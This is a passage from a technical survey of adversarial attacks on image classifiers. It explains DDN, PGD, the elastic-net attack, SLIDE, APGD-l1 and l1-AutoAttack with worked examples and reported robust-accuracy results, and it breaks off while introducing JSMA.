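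DDN is also fast enough to use for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues first trained a CIFAR-10 network normally, then trained it for 30 more passes through the data on DDN examples, with perturbations capped at an l2 norm of 1. The network's robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 was 67.6%, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network. This comparison favours DDN, because Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against l∞ attacks. DDN also took first place for untargeted attacks in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where entrants had no access to the gradients of the models they attacked.

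### PGD with an l2 budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes almost the same step as DDN, but the user fixes the limit on the perturbation's length beforehand. PGD shortens the perturbation only if it exceeds that limit, whereas DDN rescales it to the current target length at every step. Rony and colleagues point out that the fixed-budget problem is easier than finding the smallest adversarial perturbation, because a simple projection can enforce a limit on δ but not a change of label.

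A single PGD run uses only one budget, so finding the shortest perturbation means repeating the attack with different budgets. Cinà and colleagues use ten runs, starting at a budget of 1. They halve the budget after a success or double it after a failure until they have one budget that works and one that doesn't, and then bisect. On the linear example, the budgets would be 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and the tenth run would succeed at 0.4004.

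This resembles the search over c, but ε is easier to work with because it has the same meaning for every model and image, and a perturbation that fits one budget also fits every larger one. But the runs must share the available computation. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per image, which leaves roughly 100 steps for each of the ten runs, while DDN can use about 1,000 steps in a single run.

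In Cinà and colleagues' 2025 tests, DDN and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, tied for first among l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and DDN led on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack, whose search over c was shortened to fit the same limit of 2,000 queries, did not make the top five on CIFAR-10, and two implementations of DeepFool were among the five worst.

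## The elastic-net attack for l1 perturbations

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises l2 length, which does nothing to stop it from changing every pixel a little. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an l1 penalty to make the changes fewer and larger. The name is short for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks". The elastic net is a regression technique that mixes an l1 and a squared l2 penalty, and the attack applies the same mixture to the perturbation:

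minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here f is Carlini and Wagner's logit loss, c is its weight, and β is the weight of the l1 penalty. Setting β = 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner objective.

### Why an l1 penalty produces exact zeros

A squared l2 penalty adds very little for small changes. A change of 0.004 adds only 0.000016, so even a tiny reduction in the loss justifies keeping it. The l1 penalty adds β per unit of change, however small the change is. If changing a pixel lowers the rest of the objective by less than β per unit, the best change to that pixel is exactly zero.

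Ordinary gradient descent rarely finds that zero. The slope of the l1 penalty jumps from −β to β there, so the steps tend to hop back and forth across it. EAD instead uses the proximal gradient method, which leaves the l1 term out of the gradient and deals with it separately. If the gradient step proposes a change z to some value, the method replaces z with the u that minimises

½(u − z)² + β|u|

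For positive u, the slope of this expression is u − z + β, which is zero at u = z − β. That solution is positive only if z is larger than β. By the same argument, the minimum is at u = z + β when z is below −β, and at u = 0 when z is between −β and β. This rule, called soft-thresholding, reduces the size of every change by β, stopping at zero. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.30, 0.004 and −0.02 become 0.29, 0 and −0.01.

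The l1 projection in PGD performs the same subtraction, but it chooses the threshold so that the result fits the budget.

The proximal method also converges faster in theory. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) gives its error after T steps as proportional to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for gradient descent on a function with kinks. Dividing the error by ten therefore takes about ten times as many steps, instead of a hundred times as many. These rates assume a convex function, but a network's loss is not convex.

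### One iteration of EAD

Each iteration has three parts.

1. Compute the gradient of c·f + ‖δ‖₂² and take a step of size α against it.
2. Soft-threshold the change to every value.
3. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

The table follows four pixel values through the last two parts, with β = 0.01.

| Original value | Change after the gradient step | After shrinkage | After clipping | New value |
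|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues prove that shrinking and then clipping gives the exact solution for the l1 penalty and the box constraint together, so EAD does not need the tanh change of variables.

They use an accelerated version called FISTA (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which adds momentum. It computes the next gradient at a point slightly beyond the new image, in the direction of the last move:

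y = x_new + k/(k + 3) · (x_new − x_old)

where k counts iterations from zero. If a value moved from 0.65 to 0.69 at k = 7, the next gradient step starts from 0.69 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.718. The point y can lie outside the box, but this does no harm, because only the shrunk and clipped images are candidates for the final result.

β is hard to interpret because EAD uses it directly as the threshold it subtracts from changes to the image. In the standard method, which Matyasko and Chau derive, the threshold is the step size times the penalty weight. With its initial step size of 0.01, EAD therefore shrinks changes as if the l1 weight in the objective were 100β, and the factor of 100 grows as the step size decays.

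This affects one of the paper's comparisons. Chen and colleagues also tried solving the same objective with the tanh change of variables and the Adam optimiser, and found that β had little effect. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the mean l1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27, while EAD's fell from 22.63 to 13.56. They attribute the small effect to the difficulty of optimising a function with kinks. But the tanh version applied the true weight β, so it seems fairer to compare it with EAD at a β 100 times smaller. EAD still does better on that comparison, but by much less. At β = 0.0001, its mean distance was 20.98 on MNIST and 10.4 on CIFAR-10, against 22.27 and 11.51 for the tanh version at β = 0.01.

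### Choosing which adversarial image to keep

EAD searches for c much as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, with nine rounds of 1,000 steps each. Many images produced during the search receive the target label. The elastic-net rule selects from these the image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the l1 rule selects the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁.

Suppose one successful perturbation has an l1 norm of 14 and an l2 norm of 2.2, and another has norms of 17 and 2.0. With β = 0.001, their elastic-net distances are 0.014 + 4.84 = 4.854 and 0.017 + 4 = 4.017. The attack returns the second perturbation under the elastic-net rule, which is close to a plain l2 rule at such a small β, but returns the first under the l1 rule.

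A larger β usually gives a smaller l1 distance, up to a point. On CIFAR-10 with the l1 rule, the mean l1 distance fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 and then rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05, which Chen and colleagues attribute to excessive shrinking. They used β = 0.001 in their main experiments to keep the l2 and l∞ distances close to those without the penalty, so the l1 distances below are not the smallest that EAD can reach.

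### Distances on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The experiments used 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a random wrong class as the target. They also used 100 ImageNet images with nine target classes. None of the networks had a defence. EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time on all three datasets. The table gives the mean l1 distance.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
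|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 22.46 | 13.62 | 232.2 |
| Iterated gradient steps, l1 version | 32.94 | 17.53 | 526.4 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.4 | 8.18 | 69.47 |
| EAD, l1 rule | 14.11 | 6.07 | 40.9 |

Compared with Carlini–Wagner, EAD with the l1 rule cut the l1 distance by 37% on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet, but it increased the other norms. On ImageNet, the mean l2 distance rose from 0.705 to 1.598, and the largest single change rose from 0.03 to 0.293.

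EAD's win over an l2 attack at l1 distance is unsurprising. The iterated gradient attack is nominally an l1 method, but it was a weak baseline. It took only ten steps, and each step rescaled the whole gradient to a given l1 length, whereas the steepest l1 step concentrates on the largest entries. It also failed on 23% of the ImageNet attacks. EAD was clearly better than the l1 attacks available in 2017, but this comparison doesn't show how close it came to the smallest possible perturbation.

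### Transfer to a distilled network

EAD also broke defensive distillation directly, with a 100% success rate at every temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues then tested transfer by attacking an undefended MNIST network and passing the resulting images to a distilled one, trying different values of the confidence margin κ.

With random targets, the Carlini–Wagner attack's transfer rate peaked at 87.4%, at κ = 40, while EAD's peaked at 98.6%, at κ = 50 with the elastic-net rule. The gap was much wider for the hardest wrong class, where the best rates were 30.5% for Carlini–Wagner and 87% for EAD. Carlini and Wagner had reported that transfer always succeeded at κ = 40, but in this replication their attack reached 100% only for the easiest wrong class.

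EAD's advantage in transferability doesn't seem to come from larger perturbations, which tend to transfer better. At κ = 40, EAD transferred 95.2% of the time with a mean l2 distance of 4.81 and a mean l1 distance of 52, while Carlini–Wagner transferred 87.4% of the time with mean distances of 4.98 and 61. At κ = 30 and below, the two attacks transferred about equally often or Carlini–Wagner did slightly better. The paper's explanation, that shrinkage makes EAD a more robust version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, is more of a guess than a finding, and the test covers only one dataset and one defence.

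The paper's claim that l1 examples complement l2 examples in adversarial training has less support. Chen and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on 9,000 images from each attack. EAD still succeeded every time, but its mean l1 distance rose from 14.11 to 17.04 after training on EAD images, and only to 16.83 after training on both kinds. The Carlini–Wagner attack's mean l2 distance was 2.47 after training on either kind alone and 2.51 after training on both.

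### Soft-thresholding after EAD

Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, EAD is slow because each new value of c requires another full run. Matyasko and Chau's PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) keeps the soft-thresholding step but adjusts the balance between loss and distance during a single run. It raises the weight on the loss while the label is still correct and lowers that weight once the label has changed. A run takes 500 steps, whereas EAD in their experiments took nine rounds of 1,000 or 10,000 steps each.

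PDPGD has largely replaced EAD in recent tests. In Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, PDPGD ranked first among l1 attacks on CIFAR-10 and second on ImageNet. EAD ranked fifth on both in its best implementation and did much worse in another library. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), lists PDPGD among four attacks that consistently outperformed the rest on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds ensembles from a pool of attacks that excludes EAD. Its l1 ensembles use PDPGD at every query budget, though most of the queries go to a variant of PGD.

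### Norms between l1 and l2

Another way to compromise between l1 and l2 is to use a single norm with p between 1 and 2. If we ignore the box constraint, the steepest step under such a norm changes value i in proportion to

|gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

where g is the gradient of the loss. Take two values, one with half the gradient of the other. At p = 2, it receives half as much change. At p = 1.5 it receives a quarter, at p = 1.3 about a tenth, and at p = 1.1 about a thousandth. The step becomes more concentrated as p approaches 1, but unlike soft-thresholding it never sets a change exactly to zero unless the gradient itself is zero. At p = 1.01 the fraction is about 10⁻³⁰, which disappears when the computer adds it to an ordinary pixel value.

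Duhme and colleagues measured how p affects the shape of a perturbation. They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and sets of flower and traffic-sign photographs. They tested p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, plus 1.01, on both normally and adversarially trained versions of each network. They set the budgets to be equally damaging, so differences in shape do not simply reflect stronger attacks.

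They used two measures of sparsity, because counting changed pixels treats a negligible change the same as a large one. The Hoyer measure is

(√d − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

It is 0 when all the changes are the same size and 1 when only one value changes. The earlier toy perturbation (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.1) scores 0.53. The other measure is the Gini index of the sizes of the changes, which economists normally use to measure income inequality. The same perturbation scores 0.5.

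Two of the three smoothness measures smooth the perturbation at increasing strengths and record how much it changes. One uses a Gaussian blur, and the other uses a filter that removes fine detail. A perturbation that is already smooth changes little. The third measure estimates each pixel by extending the local slope from its neighbours and records the error.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, but it peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1. To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescaled every measure from 0 to 1 and chose the p whose worst score was highest. The best p was mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. It clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks, but varied more for transformers and was often 1.4 to 1.5. For one small transformer, it averaged 1.3 after normal training and 1.7 after adversarial training.

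The result at p = 1 is hard to interpret, because the attack switches there from Frank–Wolfe to a form of PGD, and both sparsity and smoothness jump between 1 and 1.01. The paper describes the PGD perturbations as less sparse in one passage and more sparse in another, but by a count of changed pixels, they were less sparse for most models. The dip in sparsity at p = 1 may therefore be due more to the algorithm than to the l1 norm.

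The preferred range also depends on the rescaling, which gives a measure that barely varies with p as much influence as one that varies a lot. Nobody in the study judged whether perturbations at p = 1.3 to 1.5 are harder to see. I would treat the range as a reason to test intermediate norms, not as a new default.

An l1 attack may not need very concentrated changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and normally trained model, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate, while the median largest change fell by 80%. Results varied more for adversarially trained models. The cap has to apply while the attack runs, so that the attack can shift the change to other values. Clipping a finished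 perturbation to the same cap lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more than applying the cap during the attack.

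## Projected-gradient attacks inside the l1 ball

EAD treats the change of label as a penalty, so it has to search for the penalty's weight c. Projected gradient descent avoids that search by fixing the l1 budget in advance. But it was a weak l1 attack for years because its step and projection both need changes that the l2 and l∞ versions do not.

### SLIDE: updating many values at once

The steepest l1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, so 20 steps can alter at most 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. Much of each step is also wasted, because a typical step at a budget of 12 has size 3, but a single pixel value can change by at most 1.

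In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) designed an attack called SLIDE (sparse l1 descent) that spreads each step over a fixed share of the image's values.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss.
2. Ignore any value that is already at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points out of the valid range.
3. Keep the values whose |gᵢ| is at or above a chosen percentile q.
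4. Change all the kept values by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the absolute changes add up to the step size.
5. Project the perturbation onto the l1 ball.

For a gradient of (5, −4, 0.5, 0.1) and a step size of 0.2, the steepest l1 step is (0.2, 0, 0, 0). If SLIDE keeps the top half of the values, its step is (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0). Keeping every value would give a scaled-down l∞ sign step, so changing q moves the attack between the l1 and l∞ extremes. A common setting keeps the top 1%, or 31 values on CIFAR-10. With a step size of 3.06, each value kept changes by about 0.1.

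Tramèr and Boneh ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With a suitable q, it raised the loss far more than either the one-coordinate step or an l1 attack based on the Frank–Wolfe method. They suspect the Frank–Wolfe attack does worse because its steps shrink in proportion to 1/k after k steps, which gives the first few steps too much influence.

SLIDE roughly matched EAD with less computation. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against l∞ attacks, robust accuracy at an l1 budget of 7.84 was 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD. Adding a black-box attack and counting an image as robust only if all three attacks failed lowered robust accuracy to 16.4%, so each attack missed some adversarial examples.

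### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

SLIDE projects onto the l1 ball, then clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The result always satisfies both constraints, but Croce and Hein showed that it is often not the nearest point that does.

Suppose an image has two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.5, and the attack proposes the change (0.8, 0.4). The l1 projection subtracts 0.35 from each change, which leaves (0.45, 0.05). But the first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.1, 0.05), which uses only 0.15 of the budget. The projection cut the second change from 0.4 to 0.05 because it did not account for the first value's upper limit of 1.

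The exact projection accounts from the start for how far each value can change. It limits the first value to 0.1, which leaves enough of the budget for the second to keep its full 0.4. The result, (0.1, 0.4), uses the whole budget and is closer to the proposed point, at a distance of 0.70 instead of 0.78.

In general, let uᵢ be the proposed change to value i, and γᵢ the room that value has in the proposed direction. The exact projection gives the change a size of

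min( max(|uᵢ| − λ, 0), γᵢ )

and keeps its sign. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the number that makes the sizes add up to exactly ε. This is soft-thresholding followed by a clip, as in EAD, but the choice of threshold allows for what the clip will remove.

As λ grows, the total decreases piecewise linearly, with breakpoints where λ equals some |uᵢ| or |uᵢ| − γᵢ. An algorithm can find λ by sorting these 2d values and stepping through them in order until the total reaches ε. This takes O(d log d) time, the same as the ordinary l1 projection.

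Reversing the order of the two steps does not solve the problem. Clipping first and then projecting happens to give the right answer in the example above, but with a budget of 0.3 it gives (0, 0.3), while the exact projection gives (0.1, 0.2). Clipping first discards the original size of the attack's change to the first value.

Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the ball and then clipping never leaves the image farther from the original, in l1 distance, than the exact projection does, and under mild conditions leaves it strictly closer. The attack therefore cannot reach part of the allowed set. In their simulations, when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the two-stage result lay deep inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE usually changes 31 values per step. Switching SLIDE to the exact projection, with no other change, improved it slightly.

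This problem is smaller for the other norms. An l∞ ball is a box, so clipping to it and then to the pixel range is exact. The usual l2 budget is 0.5, so an l2 attack runs into the limits of the pixel range less often than an l1 attack with a budget of 12.

### The steepest step inside the box

The box also changes which step is steepest. For example, with x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), a gradient of (3, 2, −1) and a budget of 0.5, the steepest step without the box adds the whole 0.5 to the first value, for a predicted rise in the loss of 1.5. But that value can increase by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping reduces the predicted rise to 0.3.

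The best possible step allocates the budget in decreasing order of gradient size. The first value has room to change by only 0.1, so the remaining 0.4 goes to the second, which has room for 0.5. Nothing is left for the third, so the step is (0.1, 0.4, 0) and the predicted rise is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1.

The number of values such a step changes depends on the image and the gradient. For random images whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, Croce and Hein calculate an average of 24.7 at a budget ε of 12, or slightly more than 2ε. A random value can move by 0.5 on average before it reaches 0 or 1, so about 24 of them use up the budget. Real photographs are not uniform noise, so 2ε is only a guide, but it gives a reason for SLIDE's denser steps, which Tramèr and Boneh had introduced purely for efficiency. The dependence on the image also counts against SLIDE's use of the same number of values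 for every image.

### APGD-l1

Croce and Hein built these corrections into APGD-l1, an l1 version of APGD, which is a self-adjusting form of PGD. APGD-l1 uses the exact projection. Like SLIDE, it changes the values with the largest gradients by equal amounts at each step. Unlike SLIDE, it adjusts both the number of values and the step size as it runs.

Steps that change only 2ε values would make slow progress in a run of 100 steps. The attack therefore starts by changing a fifth of all values at once (614 on CIFAR-10), with a step size equal to the budget. It then reviews both settings after every 4% of the run, or every four steps in a run of 100.

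At each review, the attack takes the image with the highest loss so far and counts how many of its values differ from the original. It divides that count by 1.5 to get the number of values that each of the next steps will change, so each step is sparser than the perturbation it refines.

The step size depends on whether this number is still falling. If the new number is at least 95% of the previous one, the perturbation has stopped getting sparser, and the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise, the attack resets the step size to the full budget and continues from the best image so far. The reset is meant to allow a new search with large steps, since sparser steps can reach parts of the allowed set that denser ones could not.

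With made-up counts, the first four reviews at a budget of 12 might go like this.

| Review | Values changed in the best image | Values per step from now on | Compared with before | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 614 | – | 12 |
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 65% | 12 |
| 2 | 450 | 300 | 75% | 12 |
| 3 | 441 | 294 | 98% | 8 |
| 4 | 435 | 290 | 99% | 5.33 |

Croce and Hein found that the average number of values per step was on the order of 2ε by the end of a run, although 2ε does not appear in these rules.

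The full attack, APGD-l1, also shrinks the budget during the run. The points with the highest loss usually lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, where only a few values differ from the original, and finding them can take many steps. Those points lie in the interior of a larger ball, where the attack can approach them from any direction. APGD-l1 therefore spends the first 30% of its steps with a budget of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε. Between phases, it projects the current result onto the next, smaller set and continues from there. With ε = 12, a 100-step run takes 30 steps at 36, 30 at 24 and 40 at 12. The first 60 steps produce no valid adversarial examples, but they give the last 40 a much better starting point.

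### l1-AutoAttack and l1-Square Attack

A single attack can fail on a particular model for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, guards against this by counting an image as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein assembled an l1 version with fixed settings:

- APGD-l1 with the cross-entropy loss, in five runs of 100 steps
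- APGD-l1 with a targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss, also in five runs of 100 steps
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn with 100 steps for each
- l1-Square Attack, a black-box search with 5,000 queries

Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients. At each step, it randomly changes a square patch of the image and keeps the change if it shrinks the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong-class logit. The patches get smaller as the search goes on.

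The l1 version has to keep the total change within the budget. It picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget in the other, together with a share of any unused budget. Clipping the result to the valid range, as the l2 version does, worked poorly, so Croce and Hein instead multiply the whole candidate perturbation by three and apply the exact projection. Tripling widens the gap between large and small changes, and the projection then removes many of the small ones, which makes the perturbation sparser.

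### Robust accuracy at a budget of 12

Croce and Hein tested the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and twelve networks. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the networks. Each gradient attack ran for 100 steps, except EAD, which ran for 100 steps at each of its nine values of c. The last column gives the results for the full l1-AutoAttack ensemble.

| How the network gets its robustness | No attack | EAD | SLIDE | APGD-l1 | l1-Square | Ensemble |
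|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on APGD-l1 | 87.1% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 61.3% | 71.8% | 60.3% |
| Training on l1, l2 and l∞ attacks | 82.1% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 63.5% | 46.5% |
| Training on l2 attacks | 91.5% | 40.3% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 52.7% | 26.9% |
| Training on l∞ attacks | 88.7% | 14.5% | 14.2% | 8.0% | 28.0% | 4.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.4% | 44.9% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 20.2% | 16.9% |

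APGD-l1 did better than every other attack on eleven of the twelve networks, and on six of them it beat the runner-up by more than four percentage points. It was also fast, taking 27 seconds to attack 1,000 images on a small network, compared with 25 for SLIDE and 105 for EAD.

The exception was k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Which activations are kept can change abruptly with the input, so the gradient poorly predicts how an actual change to the input will affect the output. Three other white-box attacks, including FAB, left this network's accuracy above 72%, close to its accuracy with no attack. l1-Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%, and the ensemble to 16.9%. If FAB had been the only attack used, this network would have seemed the most robust of the twelve.

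The ensemble also helps on networks with useful gradients, because its members succeed on different images. On the l∞-trained network in the table, robust accuracy was 6.1% and 6.7% under the two versions of APGD-l1 (five runs each), 13.0% under FAB and 28.0% under l1-Square Attack. All four together reduced it to 4.9%.

To check how much the ensemble misses, Croce and Hein combined five older attacks, gave them more than twice the computation, and kept the best result for each image. The ensemble found more adversarial examples than the combined attacks on seven of the twelve networks, the same number on one, and fewer on four, by at most 0.7 points. One of those four was trained on APGD-l1 and may have become slightly more resistant to that attack than to others.

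Some published l1 results overstated robustness. Xu and Yang had reported 59.6% robust accuracy for a 2020 defence, and the ensemble reduced it to 7.6%. The two multi-norm defences by Maini, Wong and Kolter fell much less, from 54.0% to 46.8% and from 53.0% to 46.5%.

In 2026, researchers still use l1-AutoAttack as a standard test. *S2O* (2026), which describes an adversarial training method, applies it at a budget of 12 alongside l2 and l∞ attacks. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, run APGD-l1 with the larger starting radii at budgets of 12 on CIFAR and 60 on ImageNet. But l1-AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble, is no longer clearly the strongest option. Scionis and colleagues used 13 defences to compare it with their own ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which did at least as well on 8 of the defences with 4,000 queries per image and on all 13 with 12,000.

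### Models trained against other norms

The l∞-trained network's 4.9% is typical of such models. On ImageNet, at an l1 budget of 60, the ensemble reduced an l∞-trained network's accuracy from 61.9% to 4.4%, while an l2-trained one kept 40.5%. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and reports that accuracy under the worst norm averaged 23.5 points below accuracy under l∞ alone. In its profiles of individual models, the l∞-trained ones were consistently weakest under l1.

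Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on a simple artificial dataset introduced by Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier robust to l∞ attacks cannot also be robust to l1 attacks. Each example has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. An l∞ attacker with a small budget can shift every weak feature until together they indicate the wrong class, but cannot flip the strong feature, which an l1 attacker can do with a budget of 2.

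When the l∞ attacker reverses the weak features of a positive example, the strong feature still indicates "positive" but the weak ones indicate "negative". The l1 attacker produces the same pattern by reversing the strong feature of a negative example. The two kinds of example have the same distribution, so a classifier can gain accuracy on one only by losing the same amount on the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks can add up to at most 100%, which is no better on average than guessing.

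Results on real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each norm. The l∞ network reached 71.0% accuracy against l∞ attacks, and the l1 network reached 66.2% against l1 attacks. They also trained a single network on the worse of the two attacks for each image. Its accuracy was a few points lower on each norm, at 65.7% for l∞ and 62.5% for l1, and it reached 61.1% when the attacker could choose either.

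On MNIST, training against l∞ attacks also caused gradient masking under l1. At a budget of 10, an l∞-trained network had 66.9% robust accuracy against SLIDE but 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack, a black-box method that uses only the predicted label. Tramèr and Boneh traced the gap to the network's first layer, which had learned filters that output zero for any pixel below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so these filters start out inactive and their gradient is zero. An l∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can't activate them, but an l1 attack can by raising a few pixels a lot. However, the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to raise.

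Training directly against l1 attacks is difficult. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on ten-step SLIDE examples, with each step updating the usual 1% of values. The network stayed robust to SLIDE throughout, but after about 4,000 training iterations its accuracy under APGD-l1 fell to nearly zero. Training with ten-step APGD-l1 instead produced the most robust network in their comparison.

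Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's fixed sparsity is the cause, because it makes the perturbations used in training all look alike. Tramèr and Boneh had encountered a similar problem and avoided it by choosing the percentile at random, between 80% and 99.5%, for each attack during training. Both observations fit this hypothesis, though Croce and Hein say they have no final explanation.

### Capping the change to each value

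In their October 2026 study of capped l1 attacks, Shirian and colleagues limited the change to each value with the same kind of exact projection, but replaced the room γᵢ with the smaller of γᵢ and the cap c. In the earlier example, where the room is (0.1, 0.5) and the budget is 0.5, a cap of 0.2 turns the proposed change of (0.8, 0.4) into (0.1, 0.2).

They ran APGD-l1, SLIDE and Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) on six normally trained networks, which gives 18 settings. The l1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, a third of the usual values. For each setting, they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

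Because this rule guarantees at least 95%, the median of 97% retained is less informative than the size of the selected caps. The median cap was 8/255, the usual l∞ budget for CIFAR-10, and the largest was 32/255. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, APGD-l1 succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. The cap reduced the median largest change by 97%.

The cap spread changes over more values even when capped and uncapped attacks used the same amount of the l1 budget. For each successful capped perturbation on a CIFAR-10 network, Shirian and colleagues reran APGD-l1 without the cap but with the same l1 length. The median largest change was 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without it. The effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², had a median of 90 with the cap and 37 without. On ImageNet, the selected caps also lowered the LPIPS distance between the original and attacked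 images, by 68% for APGD-l1. Shirian and colleagues did not ask people whether the changes were harder to see.

These results make sense for undefended networks, because a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 is also a valid l∞ attack at the usual budget, and undefended networks have no protection against l∞ attacks.

By the same logic, a cap should reduce an attack's success most on networks trained against l∞ attacks, and for APGD-l1 it did. On two l∞-trained transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD-l1 kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested. SLIDE kept at least 95% with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. On a network trained against l1 attacks, APGD-l1 kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255, although it succeeded on fewer than 9% of images even without a cap. On a network trained against all three norms,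 both attacks needed a cap of 64/255 to keep that share.

The percentages also depend on how good the uncapped attack was. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD-l1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. At the selected cap of 4/255, the success rate was 67.3%, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate. For SLIDE, the uncapped version used its original two-stage projection and the capped versions used the exact one, so the exact projection may have offset some of the harm from the cap.

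Shirian and colleagues used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images and a cap of 16/255 to compare clipping a finished perturbation with enforcing the cap at every step.

| Attack success rate, cap of 16/255 | Clipped afterwards | Capped during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-l1 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

Clipping afterwards wastes budget in the same way as SLIDE's projection onto the ball and then the box. It probably weakens FMN more than APGD-l1, because FMN searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The resulting images lie just across the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of the perturbation restores the original label. APGD-l1 maximises the loss within its budget, which moves many images far enough past the boundary to stay misclassified after some clipping.

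## Early l0 attacks: choosing which pixels to change

Under an l0 budget, an attack may change only k pixels, but it can set each of them to any valid colour. An l1 budget instead limits the total change, which can be spread over any number of values.

The hard part of an l0 attack is choosing which pixels to change. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 of them. Testing them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years, even if the best colour for every pixel were already known.

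Choosing which values to change is easy for a linear classifier, because each value contributes to the score separately. The attacker can rank the values by how much changing each one can lower the score, and change the top k. In a network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. Suppose the attacker has to cancel a margin of 2.5. Changing pixel A cancels 1, and changing B or C alone cancels 0.5, but changing B and C together cancels 3. An attack that always picks the most useful pixel next starts with A and ends up changing all three, although B and C would have been enough.

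### Counting pixels or colour values

Suppose an attack turns one grey pixel white, removes the red from a second, and changes the green and blue of a third. Its l0 size is 3 if we count pixels and 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 if we count colour values. On MNIST the two counts are the same because its images are greyscale.

A budget of k pixels allows up to 3k changed values in a colour image, so it is much looser than a budget of k values. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tested its random-search attack with both kinds of budget on a CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 attacks. The attack succeeded on 81.0% of images with a budget of 24 pixels and on 38.3% with a budget of 24 values.

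### JSMA: adding pixels two at a time

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class's output with respect to every input value. To reach a target label, the attack follows these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
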